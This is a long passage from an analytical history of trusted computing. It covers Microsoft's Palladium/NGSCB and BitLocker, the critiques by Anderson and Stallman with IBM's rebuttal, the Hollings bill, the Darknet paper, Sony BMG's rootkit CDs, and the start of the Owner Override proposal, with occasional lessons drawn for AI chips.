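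The suspicion lasted. EPIC's *Microsoft Palladium* drew attention to government documents, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, that described uses for DRM and "unique machine identifiers". In *Microsoft Aims for Protection—From Users*, a column from the week of the first public demonstration, Rapoza (2003) wrote that the main purpose of NGSCB was still to stop piracy. Ross Anderson and Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, made the broader case against trusted computing. But the internet pioneer Dave Farber told Levy that the benefits probably outweighed the dangers, and Australia's privacy commissioner saw "great privacy enhancing potential" in the design.

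### From the demonstration to BitLocker

Microsoft first showed NGSCB in public in May 2003, at its hardware conference in New Orleans. Microsoft (2003) presented it as a defence against malicious software. In the demonstration, NGSCB protected data in memory from an attacker, blocked an altered program and warned the user, and prevented a remote-control program from capturing an instant-messaging conversation. The presenters had to imitate much of the system in software because very little of the hardware existed. That October, Microsoft gave developers a preview kit and said that the first version would be for businesses and that a consumer version would come later, but gave no date for it.

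In May 2004 Microsoft announced that it was redesigning NGSCB. Customers and software companies had objected to rewriting their programs, so the new version would protect parts of Windows and existing applications directly. Microsoft also revised the protected route from the keyboard because of its cost, hardware requirements and difficulty of use. Several publications reported that the project was dead, which Microsoft denied.

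A year later Microsoft cut the plan to a single feature for Windows Vista, first called Secure Startup and later BitLocker. It combined two parts of the 2004 redesign: protecting the data on a lost or stolen laptop, and checking the start-up files before Windows ran. BitLocker encrypts the disk, and on a PC with a TPM it can seal the key to the measurements of the start-up software. Biddle led the team that built it.

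BitLocker was a small part of the original plan, which *When Will Microsoft Be Trusted?* (Brooks, 2006) described as reaching from the chip through the Windows kernel to individual windows and input devices. It does not isolate running programs or protect what they display. It also doesn't need to report anything to an outsider, so the dispute over remote attestation hardly affected it. Critics still worried about DRM, and Schneier thought Microsoft could turn BitLocker into a DRM system fairly easily, though it wasn't one. But a company could encrypt its laptops without changing its other software or persuading anyone else to take part.

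### Why Microsoft cut the plan back

The reason Palladium failed matters for anyone planning similar functions in AI chips. If public hostility stopped it, a new project could fail the same way however well it worked. But the obstacle may have been that thousands of software companies had to rewrite their programs for PCs that did not yet exist. In that case, adoption might be much easier for a few data-centre operators who buy their chips in bulk and control much of their own software.

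In a 2008 blog post, Biddle named negative perception as the biggest factor in the end of NGSCB's development. As the project's founder, he knew a great deal that outsiders did not. But he was writing three years after the cut, and a designer may well prefer to think that people misunderstood the design rather than that they did not want it. The timing also does not fit his explanation very well. The criticism was fierce in 2002, yet Microsoft carried on for almost three more years. In 2004 Biddle himself told a conference that the negative reaction had gradually faded after mid-2003 and that several Fortune 500 companies were interested.

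There is better evidence for developers' reluctance to rewrite their programs, because Microsoft gave it as a reason when it announced the redesign. It is easy to see why they objected, since a program got no protection from the nexus until its maker had split off the sensitive part as an agent, and agents could call far fewer functions than ordinary Windows programs. In its July 2003 FAQ, even Microsoft called it "too early to speculate" about which of its own applications would use the nexus.

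Missing hardware made this worse. England and colleagues wanted to avoid any significant increase in the cost of making a PC, but they needed several companies to change most of its main components. Intel turned the idea down before accepting it. Microsoft vice president Will Poole told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million units "before it really makes a difference". Until then, developers would be rewriting programs for a small number of customers, and those customers would be paying extra for hardware that few programs used. Cost was one of Microsoft's reasons for revising the keyboard path, but nothing suggests that it decided the fate of the whole project.

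Reports at the time linked the 2005 cut to Vista's deadline. Microsoft had already restarted Vista's development once and wanted to release it in 2006. The deadline can explain why the rest of NGSCB was not in Vista, but not why Microsoft never finished it afterwards, although it had said it would. Later versions of Windows used measurements and the TPM in other ways, without the nexus and agents of 2003.

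Most likely, developers' resistance and missing hardware forced the redesign, and Vista's schedule then left time for only the simplest part. Public hostility probably contributed, since a software company has less reason to rewrite a program for a system its customers distrust. But the only evidence that hostility was the main cause is Biddle's recollection, so Palladium is weak evidence that public opposition alone can stop a trusted computing project.

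## The "treacherous computing" critique and IBM's reply

Most of the case against trusted computing comes from texts that four people wrote between June and October 2002. Ross Anderson, the Cambridge security engineer, wrote first. On 20 June the New York Times previewed one of his conference papers in *Fears of Misuse of Encryption System Are Voiced* (Markoff, 2002), which reported that he called the TCPA standard a smoke screen for established companies that wanted to protect their markets. Six days later he sent a cryptography mailing list a link to *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* (Anderson, 2002), a longer attack in question-and-answer form. The FAQ soon appeared in a dozen other languages, and Anderson revised it in August 2003.

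Lucky Green, an activist who had helped break the encryption of GSM mobile phones, spoke at the hacker conference DEF CON on 3 August. In *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance*, Green (2002) warned that owners would never again be able to copy data against the wishes of media companies. The name "treacherous computing" came from an essay by Richard Stallman that circulated in October. Bill Arbaugh of the University of Maryland, whose doctoral research Anderson had credited with the ideas behind TCPA, was more moderate and wanted to repair the design.

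### Who gives the orders

Stallman (2002), in *Can you trust your computer?*, began by asking whom a computer should take its orders from. He expected companies to put keys in PCs where the owners could not reach them. Programs would use those keys to control which other programs could run and which documents the owner could open. They would also download new rules, and some functions would stop if the owner blocked the updates.

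Stallman compared this with GNU Privacy Guard, a free encryption program. Someone who receives a file encrypted with it can decrypt the file and then print, copy or forward it. A trusted computing program would let the recipient read the text on screen but not obtain an unencrypted file. The encryption might be equally good in both cases, but the recipient would control the key only with GNU Privacy Guard.

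In *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, Anderson asked who would gain control of computers if their owners lost it. He thought the first TCPA specification pointed to certification authorities under an industry consortium. Microsoft then said that Palladium would have no central authority, and that the makers of each program or the owners of each film would decide which machines to accept. This did not reassure Anderson, because a company selling a version of Linux could sue a single authority that rejected it, but now it might have to persuade many film and software companies in different countries.

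The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) Main Specification* (2002) supports a narrower version of the claim. Under it, a verifier (called the Challenger) that accepts a machine's measurements can store keys in the TPM that the chip will release only while the same software is running. This gives an outsider control over some data on the PC, but not over the PC itself. Whether the owner should mind depends on the data. Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe, gave Anderson the example of a car's odometer, which a seller should not be able to wind back.

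### The cost of leaving Microsoft

Anderson's best argument uses the example of a law firm that wants to replace Microsoft Office with OpenOffice, a free rival. In 2003, the firm would have had to install the new programs, train its staff and convert its files. Five years later, Anderson imagined, it would also have protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients, and would need a signed digital certificate from each client giving permission to move them to another program. The firm would stay with Office, and Microsoft could raise the price.

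He supported this with the result from software economics that a software company is worth roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. He did not derive it, but the derivation is short. The dollar figures here are illustrative.

1. Suppose OpenOffice is free and just as good as Office, and moving to it would cost the law firm $50,000.
2. Microsoft can charge the firm up to $50,000 over the coming years, counted in today's money. If it charges more, the firm saves money by leaving.
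3. If Microsoft charges much less, it gives up money that the firm would have paid to avoid the move. The present value of the firm's future payments should therefore be close to $50,000.
4. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so these payments are nearly all profit. Adding them up for all customers gives the value of the business, which is therefore about equal to the customers' total switching costs.
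5. Now suppose each client's certificate takes $200 worth of somebody's time. A thousand certificates add $200,000, the cost of leaving rises to $250,000, and Microsoft can charge five times as much for the same program.

On this theory, a software company can become more valuable by finding more customers or by making it more expensive for each one to leave. Microsoft already had most of the customers for office software, so Anderson concluded that it could outgrow the market only by increasing lock-in. He thought this explained why Bill Gates had found e-mail and documents more interesting than music.

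Anderson admitted that the theory had "ifs and buts". It requires the rival product to be equally good and the seller to be able to charge each customer a different price. Sellers competing for new customers can also give some of the money back. Anderson quoted the economist Hal Varian on printers, which manufacturers sell cheaply because they expect to profit from the ink. But Varian added that the same practice deserves more suspicion where there is little competition, and named operating systems as an example.

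These qualifications do little to weaken the law-firm example, which requires only that leaving become more expensive, not that Microsoft do anything underhand. Each client protects its own files for good reasons, and the firm finds it hard to leave as a result. The clients might all agree to a simple method of transfer, but no single client would have much reason to arrange one.

Green (2002) added a legal obstacle in *Two additional TCPA/Palladium plays*, arguing that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act would make it illegal to write a program that opened protected Word files without Microsoft's permission. The Act, a 1998 US law, restricts tools for getting around copy protection. The FBI had arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov after the 2001 DEF CON over software that opened one of Adobe's protected formats, and the public had blamed Adobe. Green thought Microsoft could avoid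 similar blame because the owners of the documents would call the FBI themselves.

### Erasing documents from a distance

Green also worked out how a company might erase a document on someone else's computer. Microsoft's expiring documents needed a clock that the reader could not set back. PCs had no such clock and TCPA did not require one, so programs would have to get the time from a server on the internet. Whenever a program did so, its maker could also send it a blacklist. The list might identify a document by its own number, by the serial number of the program that created it, or by the key of the person who licensed that program. Every copy could then become unreadable because of an unpaid bill or a court order.

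Anderson expected censorship to arrive gradually. A police force would get an order against child pornography, then someone suing for libel would get one, and eventually a dictator's secret police would delete everything a dissident had written. Stallman gave a more ordinary example, in which a manager sends an employee an illegal order in an e-mail that only the company's computers can open and that disappears after two weeks. The employee cannot prove who gave the order, and a reporter who receives a copy cannot read it.

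Stallman's example is more convincing than Anderson's because it needs no blacklist, no court and no co-operation between software companies. Any employer could set such a rule using features that Microsoft was already promoting. Anderson's dictator could censor a dissident only if the dissident wrote in a protected format and the programs people used checked the blacklist, so a leaflet in plain text would survive.

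Green and Anderson both acknowledged that companies could already do part of this with ordinary software updates. Green noted that an update could deliver a blacklist of pirated programs, and Anderson noted that Microsoft could restrict its media player with a patch. But a user could refuse the update or alter the program to ignore the list. Sealed storage would make such restrictions much harder to escape.

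Some of Anderson's own evidence suggests employers would have used these powers sparingly. He wrote that government systems for controlling classified documents had prevented "even more good things" than bad ones. A company that made all its e-mail unreadable after 90 days might break export laws that required it to keep some messages for three years, or accounting rules that required six.

### Free software with a certificate

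Stallman's movement distributes much of its software under the General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use and change a program but requires whoever distributes a changed version to publish its source code. Anderson described how a company could obey the licence and still defeat its purpose. IBM and HP were apparently preparing a version of Linux for trusted computing. They would pay a laboratory to evaluate it, and each PC would then need a certificate to use that version with protected services. Everyone would get the source code and could legally change it, but the changed version would have a different hash, so the certificate would not cover it.

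Anderson gave the example of the Linux that Sony supplied for its PlayStation 2. The console would not run an altered copy. He worried that volunteers would stop writing free software if companies could take it over in this way. Stallman went further and warned that under some designs nobody could install a free operating system.

Anderson had asked publicly whether HP planned to do this. Zaba (2002) replied in *Ross's TCPA paper*, though not officially on HP's behalf. Zaba, who worked a few yards from HP's TCPA team, called the idea a "far-fetched imagining" and pointed out that HP had released its own changes to the core of Linux under the GPL.

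This was good evidence about HP's intentions, and the TCPA specification did not require anyone to certify Linux. But the outcome Anderson described does not depend on a certificate from the consortium, because a bank that accepted only one commercial version of Linux would have the same effect.

Arbaugh (2002), in *The TCPA; What’s wrong; What’s right and what to do about*, agreed with Anderson about the GPL. As a remedy, he proposed letting owners load their own root certificates, so that they could decide whose signatures their PCs relied on. This would have secured their choice of operating system, but film companies could still have refused to accept that choice. Arbaugh conceded that owners who loaded their own certificates might be unable to watch protected films.

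### The off switch

In 2003 Anderson agreed that owners could switch trusted computing off, unless an administrator had made it compulsory. But he said the chip would then withhold the keys to their files and bank accounts. He compared this to the way many people used Microsoft Word only because their colleagues sent them Word documents. He thought that by 2008 the consequences of switching off might be "simply intolerable".

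Stallman also used Word as an example, and concluded that people who decided individually would give in, so he wanted them to refuse together. He warned customers against judging a program by its terms when they bought it, since the supplier could change those terms once they depended on it.

Zaba reached the opposite conclusion on economic grounds. If customers saw no benefit in the chip, manufacturers would leave it out to save a few dollars. This had happened to a fast infrared link that HP helped develop. An industry consortium promoted it and manufacturers began to build it into PCs, but buyers did not care enough, and most PCs soon came without it.

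But nobody needed an infrared port to use a bank account. Zaba was considering whether buyers would want the chip, while Anderson expected other people to require it of them. Which of them is right depends largely on how many PCs already have a working chip. A bank that requires one would turn away 95 percent of its customers if only 5 percent of PCs have it, but very few if 95 percent do. At that point, each service that adds the requirement gives the remaining owners another reason to comply. So owners could have a real choice for years and then lose most of it without any change to the switch.

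Arbaugh also complained that nobody could disable a TPM completely, and he was right. Even a disabled TPM keeps accepting measurements, so that its record is complete if somebody enables it later. He thought this would help stop people from running the operating system of their choice, but recording a software hash does not stop the software from running.

### Safford's rebuttal

David Safford of IBM Research answered Anderson, Green and Arbaugh in October 2002. He wrote for himself, not for IBM, and had checked his statements on a PC with a TCPA chip that ran both Windows and Linux. He mainly complained that the critics treated TCPA, Palladium and DRM as one thing. TCPA had specified only a chip, Palladium needed much more, and DRM was something a program might do with either.

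Safford called DRM "stupid" because it could never work and took away rights consumers already had. But he thought condemning the chip because of DRM was like banning encryption because terrorists can use it. Zaba had made a similar comparison in June.

Safford was right about most of the technical facts, including that the chip could not control which software ran. Anderson and Green had both described a list of approved hardware and a list of revoked serial numbers, but Safford found neither in any TCPA specification or product. TCPA did not certify software. Safford also disputed Anderson's claim that the technology destroyed value for users, because he wanted his own keys and files protected from viruses. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Safford II* (2002) credited him with correcting some misconceptions in the early debate.

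He even disclosed that outside parties could not yet verify that IBM's chips were genuine. Verification would have required IBM to record each chip's endorsement key during manufacture, which it had never done because no customer had asked.

He was less convincing when he argued that TCPA was separate from Palladium. Palladium's co-founder Paul England was on the technical committee for the TCPA specification, and the consortium designed TPM 1.2 partly for Microsoft. Anderson had little evidence for linking the two projects in June 2002, but he was right that they were connected.

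Safford also argued that TCPA had not designed the chip for DRM, because the chip had little protection against its owner, whom DRM has to treat as an attacker. This is reasonable evidence of what the designers wanted. The weakness would matter a great deal to a film company, since one person with the right equipment could copy a film for everybody. But it would not help the law firm in Anderson's example, because a firm is unlikely to hire engineers to break into its own PCs, especially when that means breaking its clients' rules.

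### What Anderson changed

Anderson's revised FAQ of August 2003 corrected several of the statements that Safford had attacked.

| Subject | 2002 version | 2003 version |
|---|---|---|
| The chip during start-up | Checks each piece of software and runs it | Passively stores a hash of the PC's state |
| Lists of approved hardware and revoked software | The chip checks them | Microsoft's nexus checks them |
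| Switching off | The chip still looks for pirated operating systems | The owner can switch off, but protected files stay locked |
| Leaving Microsoft | Becomes more expensive, so upgrades can cost more | Requires permission from a thousand clients in the law-firm example |

Anderson presented the new description of the chip as a change in the technology, writing that the chip had supervised the start-up in the "initial version". But the TCPA specification of February 2002, four months older than his first FAQ, already had other components take the measurements and the TPM store them. His earlier description had been wrong, and he did not admit this in the revision.

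Moving the lists to the nexus also corrected little, because the nexus did not exist as a product and Microsoft had ruled out both central certification and searches for illegal copies.

Anderson later dropped his most dramatic claim. In 2002 he had written that the American government could shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs in a war by revoking their Windows licences, and that switching the chip off would not help. The later version has a joke about a president with a red button that turns off all the PCs in China, which Anderson called a slight exaggeration. That revision also introduced the law firm example. His argument was better for depending less on what the chip did and more on what companies would gain by using it.

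### Why the denial did not settle the matter

The critics had already argued about this among themselves and with outsiders on the cryptography mailing list. On 6 August 2002, an anonymous reader of Green's slides asked where the revocation lists had come from, in *USENIX Security TCPA/Palladium Panel Wednesday* (AARG!Anonymous, 2002). The reader asked whether Green had inside knowledge of a future version, or was falsely claiming that the lists were already in the design in order to keep them out of it.

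Adam Back, another member of the list, defended Green an hour and a half later. Back (2002), in *USENIX Security TCPA/Palladium Panel Wednesday*, distinguished the functions the companies had documented from those somebody could add once owners no longer controlled the most privileged part of the machine. He wrote that leaving a function out of the first version did not safeguard against its later deployment. He also complained about the lack of clear technical documents. Biddle (2002), in *USENIX Security TCPA/Palladium Panel Wednesday*, apologised for this on Palladium's behalf the same evening.

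Safford was right about the 2002 specification, but as Back pointed out, this could not settle what would come later. The specification's change history lists 22 drafts and releases between July 2000 and February 2002. Creating a revocation list also did not require changing the chip. Safford wrote that people could make one "with or without TCPA". But outsiders needed the chip to reliably detect that an owner had altered the program to ignore the list.

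IBM's unrecorded endorsement keys illustrate the problem. In 2002 they were a good reason not to worry about remote attestation on an IBM laptop. But IBM had left the keys unrecorded for lack of demand, and a few large customers could have persuaded it to record them without the laptop's owner having any say.

The comparison with encryption has a similar gap. A person who encrypts a file can keep everyone else out, including the company that sold the program. Attestation can also serve the owner, for instance when a company checks its own laptops. But an outsider can use the same function against the owner, so it is reasonable to ask, before accepting the chip, who will be able to demand a report. Stallman took this to an extreme in a later postscript to *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, where he wrote that what the technology's supporters say is "often correct, just not important".

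A possible abuse is not necessarily a likely one. Back tried to show that these abuses were likely by citing the records of those involved: Intel's serial number, Microsoft's treatment of competitors, and the government's attempts at key escrow. These were fair reasons for distrust, but no one could use them to predict which abuse would occur. The critics also weakened their case by describing possible functions as existing ones. An engineer who looked for the revocation list and did not find it had a reason to doubt the law-firm argument too, although that argument did not depend on the list.

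Arbaugh avoided this difficulty by asking for changes to the design instead of predicting what companies would do. He called the specification "unacceptable" as it stood, but said the technology had great promise. Besides the root certificates and a complete off switch, he asked for better privacy, example code for open-source developers, and a workshop where outsiders could learn about the design and criticise it.

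Safford welcomed the workshop and said that IBM was already preparing to release its Linux code. On privacy, Arbaugh had suggested research into zero-knowledge systems, and one such system, Direct Anonymous Attestation, appeared the following year. Safford said the idea of replaceable root certificates was a misunderstanding, because the chip contained no certificates and owners could replace every key except the endorsement key. He was correct, but outsiders could still decide which software they would accept. The EFF (2004), which judged some but not all of the criticisms "well-taken", later complained that the consortium's published principles mostly avoided the question of coercion.

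## Copy protection: the Hollings bill, the Darknet paper and Sony BMG's discs

Safford complained in October 2002 that critics treated TCPA, Palladium and DRM as one thing. He was right about the specifications, but the critics had a reason to connect them. That March, three months before Palladium became public, Senator Fritz Hollings had proposed making copy protection compulsory in almost every computer sold in the United States. Anderson called the TPM the "Fritz chip" after him.

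### A bill for every device

Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. On 21 March 2002, he and five other senators introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*. They argued that film and television companies were holding back their best material because people could copy it, and that households would not pay for broadband or digital television without that material. The bill gave device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups a year to agree on a security standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, would write one. Once the standard took effect, nobody could sell a new "digital media device" that did not use it.

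The bill's definition covered any hardware or software that copied copyrighted works in digital form, or turned them into something people could see or hear. That included DVD players, PCs and even text editors, since a text editor can copy a poem. The bill would also have made it illegal to knowingly remove or alter the security technology. Any software in the standard had to use open source code, so owners could have read the code that restricted them but could not legally have changed it.

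The Hollings bill included some protection for viewers. The rules had to take account of fair use, the part of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Copyright owners could not stop people from recording a television programme for use at home, and a court could award damages of $200 to $2,500 each time an owner broke the rules.

The bill did not mention TPMs or attestation, so Anderson went beyond its text when he wrote that Hollings had tried to make trusted computing compulsory. But his suspicion was reasonable, because the bill's standard had to resist attack and carry out copyright owners' directions even on PCs whose owners could replace any program. Ordinary software could hardly have done that, and the largest computer companies were already promoting a chip that might help.

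The computer industry opposed the mandate. One of its trade groups, CCIA (2002), said the next day that the bill would require manufacturers to get the FCC's written approval to improve their own products and would do nothing to prevent illegal copying. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said he could not support the bill, according to MDWiki's *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act*. Within months, InternetNews' *Hollings To Introduce Own Broadband Bill* (2002) called it "wildly unpopular". The bill failed, and Hollings lost his committee chairmanship after the Republicans won the Senate that November.

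The Hollings bill's failure left the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in force. That law restricted tools for removing copy protection but did not require manufacturers to add any. It did little to stop copying, as the case of DVDs shows. In *Copyright and DRM*, a chapter of his 2020 textbook, Anderson explains that a poor design had reduced the DVD encryption key to an effective 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked out the encryption method and wrote a program to decrypt the discs. Industry lawyers got injunctions against people who put the program online, and others responded by printing it on T-shirts.

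Companies also used copy-protection laws to stop people from refilling printer cartridges and repairing broken devices. This is an example of scope expansion, the use of a mechanism beyond its original purpose, although here the mechanism was a law rather than a chip.

### One unprotected copy

Four Microsoft engineers who worked on Palladium did not expect copy protection to work either. In November 2002 Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, set out why, speaking for themselves and not for Microsoft. By "darknet" they meant all the networks and tools that people use to share files, including cassettes passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

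1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed film, song or program will be able to copy it.
2. People will copy things if they can and if the things interest them.
3. Fast connections link these people to each other.

The first assumption can hold even if most people lack the skill to break the protection. An expert might defeat it, or somebody might leak a film before the studio has protected it. After that, the other two assumptions are enough for the copy to spread.

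The size of the audience matters a great deal here, as a short calculation shows. Its figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. If each recipient has a probability *p* of extracting and sharing a file, and *n* people receive it independently, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one recipient in 100,000 would leak a protected file, a film with a million buyers has a 99.995 percent chance of leaking, but a memo sent to ten people has only about a 0.01 percent chance. The same protection could therefore be useless for the film and very good for the memo. Biddle and colleagues likewise limited their argument to mass-market goods, excluding military, industrial and personal secrets.

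Better hardware would help less than this formula suggests. If it made extraction a hundred times rarer, the chance that the film leaked would fall to about 10 percent. But someone who has learned to extract one film can extract the next. Among 50 million customers, the chance that at least one could do this would still be over 99 percent.

Biddle and colleagues also considered whether lawsuits could stop copies from spreading. Lawsuits had already closed central music servers and then Napster, a file-sharing service that kept a central index of its users' songs. Gnutella had no central index, but a small fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and anyone could find those users' internet addresses. The engineers thought lawsuits might well succeed against such global networks too. They expected that students would then share files with friends, who would pass them on to their families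 and coworkers, and that encryption would make this sharing very hard to observe. A few enthusiasts who belonged to several groups could spread popular titles between them.

So the conclusion depended on how well the groups were connected. Even weak DRM would work well if they were isolated, but the best DRM would fail if everyone could get every file instantly. The engineers expected efficient sharing to survive, at least for some users. LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* reported their conclusion that the usual ways of shutting down such sharing were likely to be ineffective.

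The Darknet paper also criticised Hollings's approach, which it saw as a step towards requiring every player to look for watermarks, hidden marks in a film or song. A player that found one would play the file only with a licence. The paper argued that simple changes to a file could strip the mark, and that the detectors would share secret keys that someone would extract and publish. People would replace a software detector, and pirates would defeat a hardware one within days, while consumers expected to keep their hardware for years.

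The Darknet paper never mentions Palladium, but its argument applies to that system. DRM is weakest when a method that breaks one machine breaks them all, which the engineers called "break once, break everywhere". DVD encryption had this weakness. Palladium might have avoided it, because each PC's TPM had its own keys, and extracting them from one PC would not unlock another. But a pirate who had extracted a film from one PC would not need to break into a second, since everybody else could play the unprotected copy. The engineers expected attackers to subvert some machines in any system, whether it relied on hardware or software, and Palladium's designers had not required protection against hardware attacks. AI chips are different, because people cannot download copies of a chip whose protection has been broken.

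Stronger DRM could even reduce sales, because restrictions make a purchased song less useful than a free pirated copy. A song sold as an ordinary MP3 file is as useful as the pirated one. Biddle and colleagues concluded that a seller would probably make more money without protection, and had to compete with piracy on convenience and price.

The Darknet paper is good evidence that the people building Palladium did not believe it could end piracy. It is weaker evidence that nobody would use Palladium for DRM, since record companies kept buying copy protection that could not keep songs off the internet. A restriction that fails to stop pirates still inconveniences the customers who leave it in place.

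### What the discs installed

In 2005 Sony BMG, the world's second-largest record company, sold music CDs that installed copy protection on Windows PCs. It had licensed two programs, XCP from the British company First 4 Internet and MediaMax from SunnComm of Arizona. Both started through autorun, a Windows feature that runs a program from a disc when someone inserts it.

*Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode*, by Halderman and Felten of Princeton University, analyses the two programs. XCP displayed a licence agreement. While the user read it, the installer searched the PC for nearly 200 known copying programs, and ejected the disc if one was still running after 30 seconds. If the user accepted, XCP installed drivers that prevented other programs from reading the music, so the user had to play it with Sony BMG's own player.

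XCP also installed a rootkit, the kind of software that intruders use to hide on a computer. It altered how Windows listed files, settings and running programs, hiding any whose name began with a particular five characters. XCP's own files had such names. MediaMax did not hide itself, but it copied files to the PC before showing its licence and left them there even if the user declined. If the user later inserted a MediaMax disc again, the program could switch itself on permanently.

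Mark Russinovich, a programmer, discovered the XCP rootkit by accident on one of his own machines while testing a rootkit detector he had helped write. He published his findings on 31 October 2005. XCP hid any program whose name began with the right five characters, not only its own, and malware writers used this to hide at least two Trojan horses.

Removing the software caused further problems. Deleting XCP by hand could disable the CD drive. To get the official uninstaller, customers had to fill in two online forms and wait several days for e-mails. The uninstaller left behind a component that let any malicious website run programs on the PC, and SunnComm's uninstaller for MediaMax had the same flaw. A patch for a different security hole in MediaMax could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent.

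Halderman and Felten attributed much of this to the suppliers' incentives. First 4 Internet and SunnComm were small companies with little reputation to lose, and each wanted its software on as many PCs as possible so that other record companies would buy it. Sony BMG had far more to lose but probably knew less about the software.

All this did little to protect the music. Users could stop the installation by holding down the Shift key or by covering the outer edge of the disc with a felt-tip pen. Sony BMG gave customers instructions for making unprotected copies because so many of them wanted to put the songs on an iPod. Halderman and Felten cited the Darknet paper and concluded that the company could only have hoped to stop people from copying discs for their friends, not to keep songs off file-sharing networks.

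### The recall and the settlements

The best figures are in the Arizona Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance*, from a settlement that 39 states and the District of Columbia reached with Sony BMG in late 2006.

| Software | First sold | Titles | Discs distributed | Known security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCP | April 2005 | 52 | About 5 million | Yes |
| MediaMax 5.0 | May 2005 | 27 | 6.9 million | Yes |
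| MediaMax 3.0 | 2003 | 35 | 10.3 million | None reported |

Other disc counts are similar. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Lockyer Announces Settlement with SONY BMG* gives more than 12.6 million discs made between January and November 2005, compared with about 11.9 million for the first two rows of the table. Halderman and Felten, who took their numbers from a lawsuit, give a total of over 20 million discs, compared with 17.2 million in the table, although they list only 37 MediaMax titles where the states list 62.

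Sony BMG began recalling the XCP discs in November 2005. Consumers had bought about 3 million of the 5 million discs, and a year later about 3 million were still in circulation. A class-action settlement in May 2006 gave customers free downloads, plus cash if they had an XCP disc. The states also made Sony BMG pay up to $175 to anyone whose CD drive had stopped working. They banned hidden files and required the company to make its software removable with the standard Windows tool and to have an outside expert test any future DRM.

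In January 2007 Sony BMG settled with the Federal Trade Commission as well. The FTC's chairman, Deborah Platt Majoras, said "consumers' computers belong to them". The commission also alleged that the discs had monitored what people listened to and used this information to send them advertisements. The states' settlement, however, mentions an outside audit that found no such monitoring. Sony BMG did not admit breaking the law.

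Neither settlement banned DRM, and the states expressly took no position on whether Sony BMG could limit copying. The company could still sell discs that wouldn't play on a PC unless the customer installed its software, as long as it disclosed this on the packaging. The regulators protected the owner's right to know about the software and to decline it. As with Microsoft's promises about Palladium, though, an owner who declined might have to do without the content, in this case the music on that PC.

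XCP and MediaMax were ordinary Windows software and did not use a TPM, attestation or any other special hardware. A TPM might even have helped to expose the rootkit, which was a driver that loaded early in the start-up, because a PC that measured its drivers would have recorded it. But Russinovich could examine XCP only because he could inspect everything on his PC. Palladium would have stopped every other program, including any tool he might have used, from reading an agent's memory.

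People connected the case with the TPM anyway. In May 2008 Nolan Bushnell, who founded the games company Atari, predicted that the chip would let publishers encrypt games in a way that internet users could not crack. Schneier (2008), in *TPM to End Piracy*, dismissed this as "famous last words", since there were many ways to hack the system. In the comments, one reader called the chip the ultimate rootkit, and another replied that blaming the TPM for abuses by software was like blaming Intel for viruses that run on its processors. The next day somebody brought up Sony's rootkits as an example of what trusted computing would protect. Another reader had pointed out that the chip sat idle in most PCs. Its reputation probably depended so much on copy protection partly because most owners had no experience of its other uses.

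### Where DRM went

By 2009 the largest music download shops, including Apple's, were selling songs without DRM that customers could copy freely, as the Darknet paper had recommended. Streaming later made copying less important, because subscribers lose access to the songs when they stop paying, and few people bother to pirate music they can play cheaply at any time.

Film companies kept DRM but put it in browsers and graphics hardware. *Copyright and DRM* describes a dispute that began in 2012, when the organisation that sets web standards considered a standard way for browsers to play protected video. Browser makers would then need a closed component, such as Google's Widevine, to show films from services like Netflix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was the last major company to give in, because it concluded that most of its users would switch browsers if it refused. Stallman had predicted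 this kind of pressure in 2002, though it arose without a TPM.

People still disagree publicly about whether streaming companies use the TPM. The Free Software Foundation claimed that most major streaming platforms decrypt video with it. Garrett (2025), who writes TPM software for a living, rejected this in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*. Garrett knew of no streaming platform that used the chip "in any way whatsoever" (quoted in OSNews). The hardware that protects video is in the graphics processor (GPU).

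It is very unlikely that anyone has used TPMs for consumer DRM on a large scale. One reason is that a TPM is far too slow to decrypt a film. A streaming company could still use the TPM to check a PC's software before sending the key to a faster chip, but Garrett's statement covers that use too, and he would probably have heard of it. Anderson had warned about TPM-based DRM for years, so he had good reason to point to a success. Instead, *Copyright and DRM* says that the Trusted Computing Group's attempt to build DRM into the PC failed for business and technical reasons.

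Bushnell's prediction about games failed as well. Publishers moved much of each game onto their own servers, where players could not copy it, and some began giving the rest away. Games did eventually use the TPM, but to deter cheating rather than copying. In *Yes for DRM*, LWN reader excors (2025) described how the shooting game Valorant uses attestation to make it harder for banned cheaters to return with a new free account.

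Office documents went the same way as games. In 2003 Microsoft started selling software for e-mails that the recipient could not copy and that would disappear after a month, but companies disliked being tied to Microsoft. *Copyright and DRM* points out that such limits are now easy to set in online services like Office 365 and Gmail, and that the result is not very different from what trusted computing might have produced. The provider keeps the document on its servers and decides who can open it, so it has much less need to know what software the reader's PC is running.

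## The Owner Override proposal

Like Arbaugh, Schoen wanted to repair the TPM's design, but his 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) concentrated on one change. He proposed letting only a computer's owner make the chip sign a false report.

The idea came out of an October 2002 meeting where people from TCPA and Intel asked the EFF how to redesign trusted computing so that it mainly helped people trust their own computers, according to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002). Schoen noticed that the specification already required the hardware to distinguish a person at the machine from a program, so that a virus could not give certain commands. His first version used this check to let owners open any sealed file, whatever rule its program had set. Within days, Felten praised the idea in Princeton CITP's *Schoen* (2002) but pointed out that people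 other than the owner often get physical access to a machine.

By October 2003, when the EFF published the full paper, the override required the owner's credentials as well as physical presence, and it now applied to attestation instead of sealed files.

### Why an outsider's ignorance is useful

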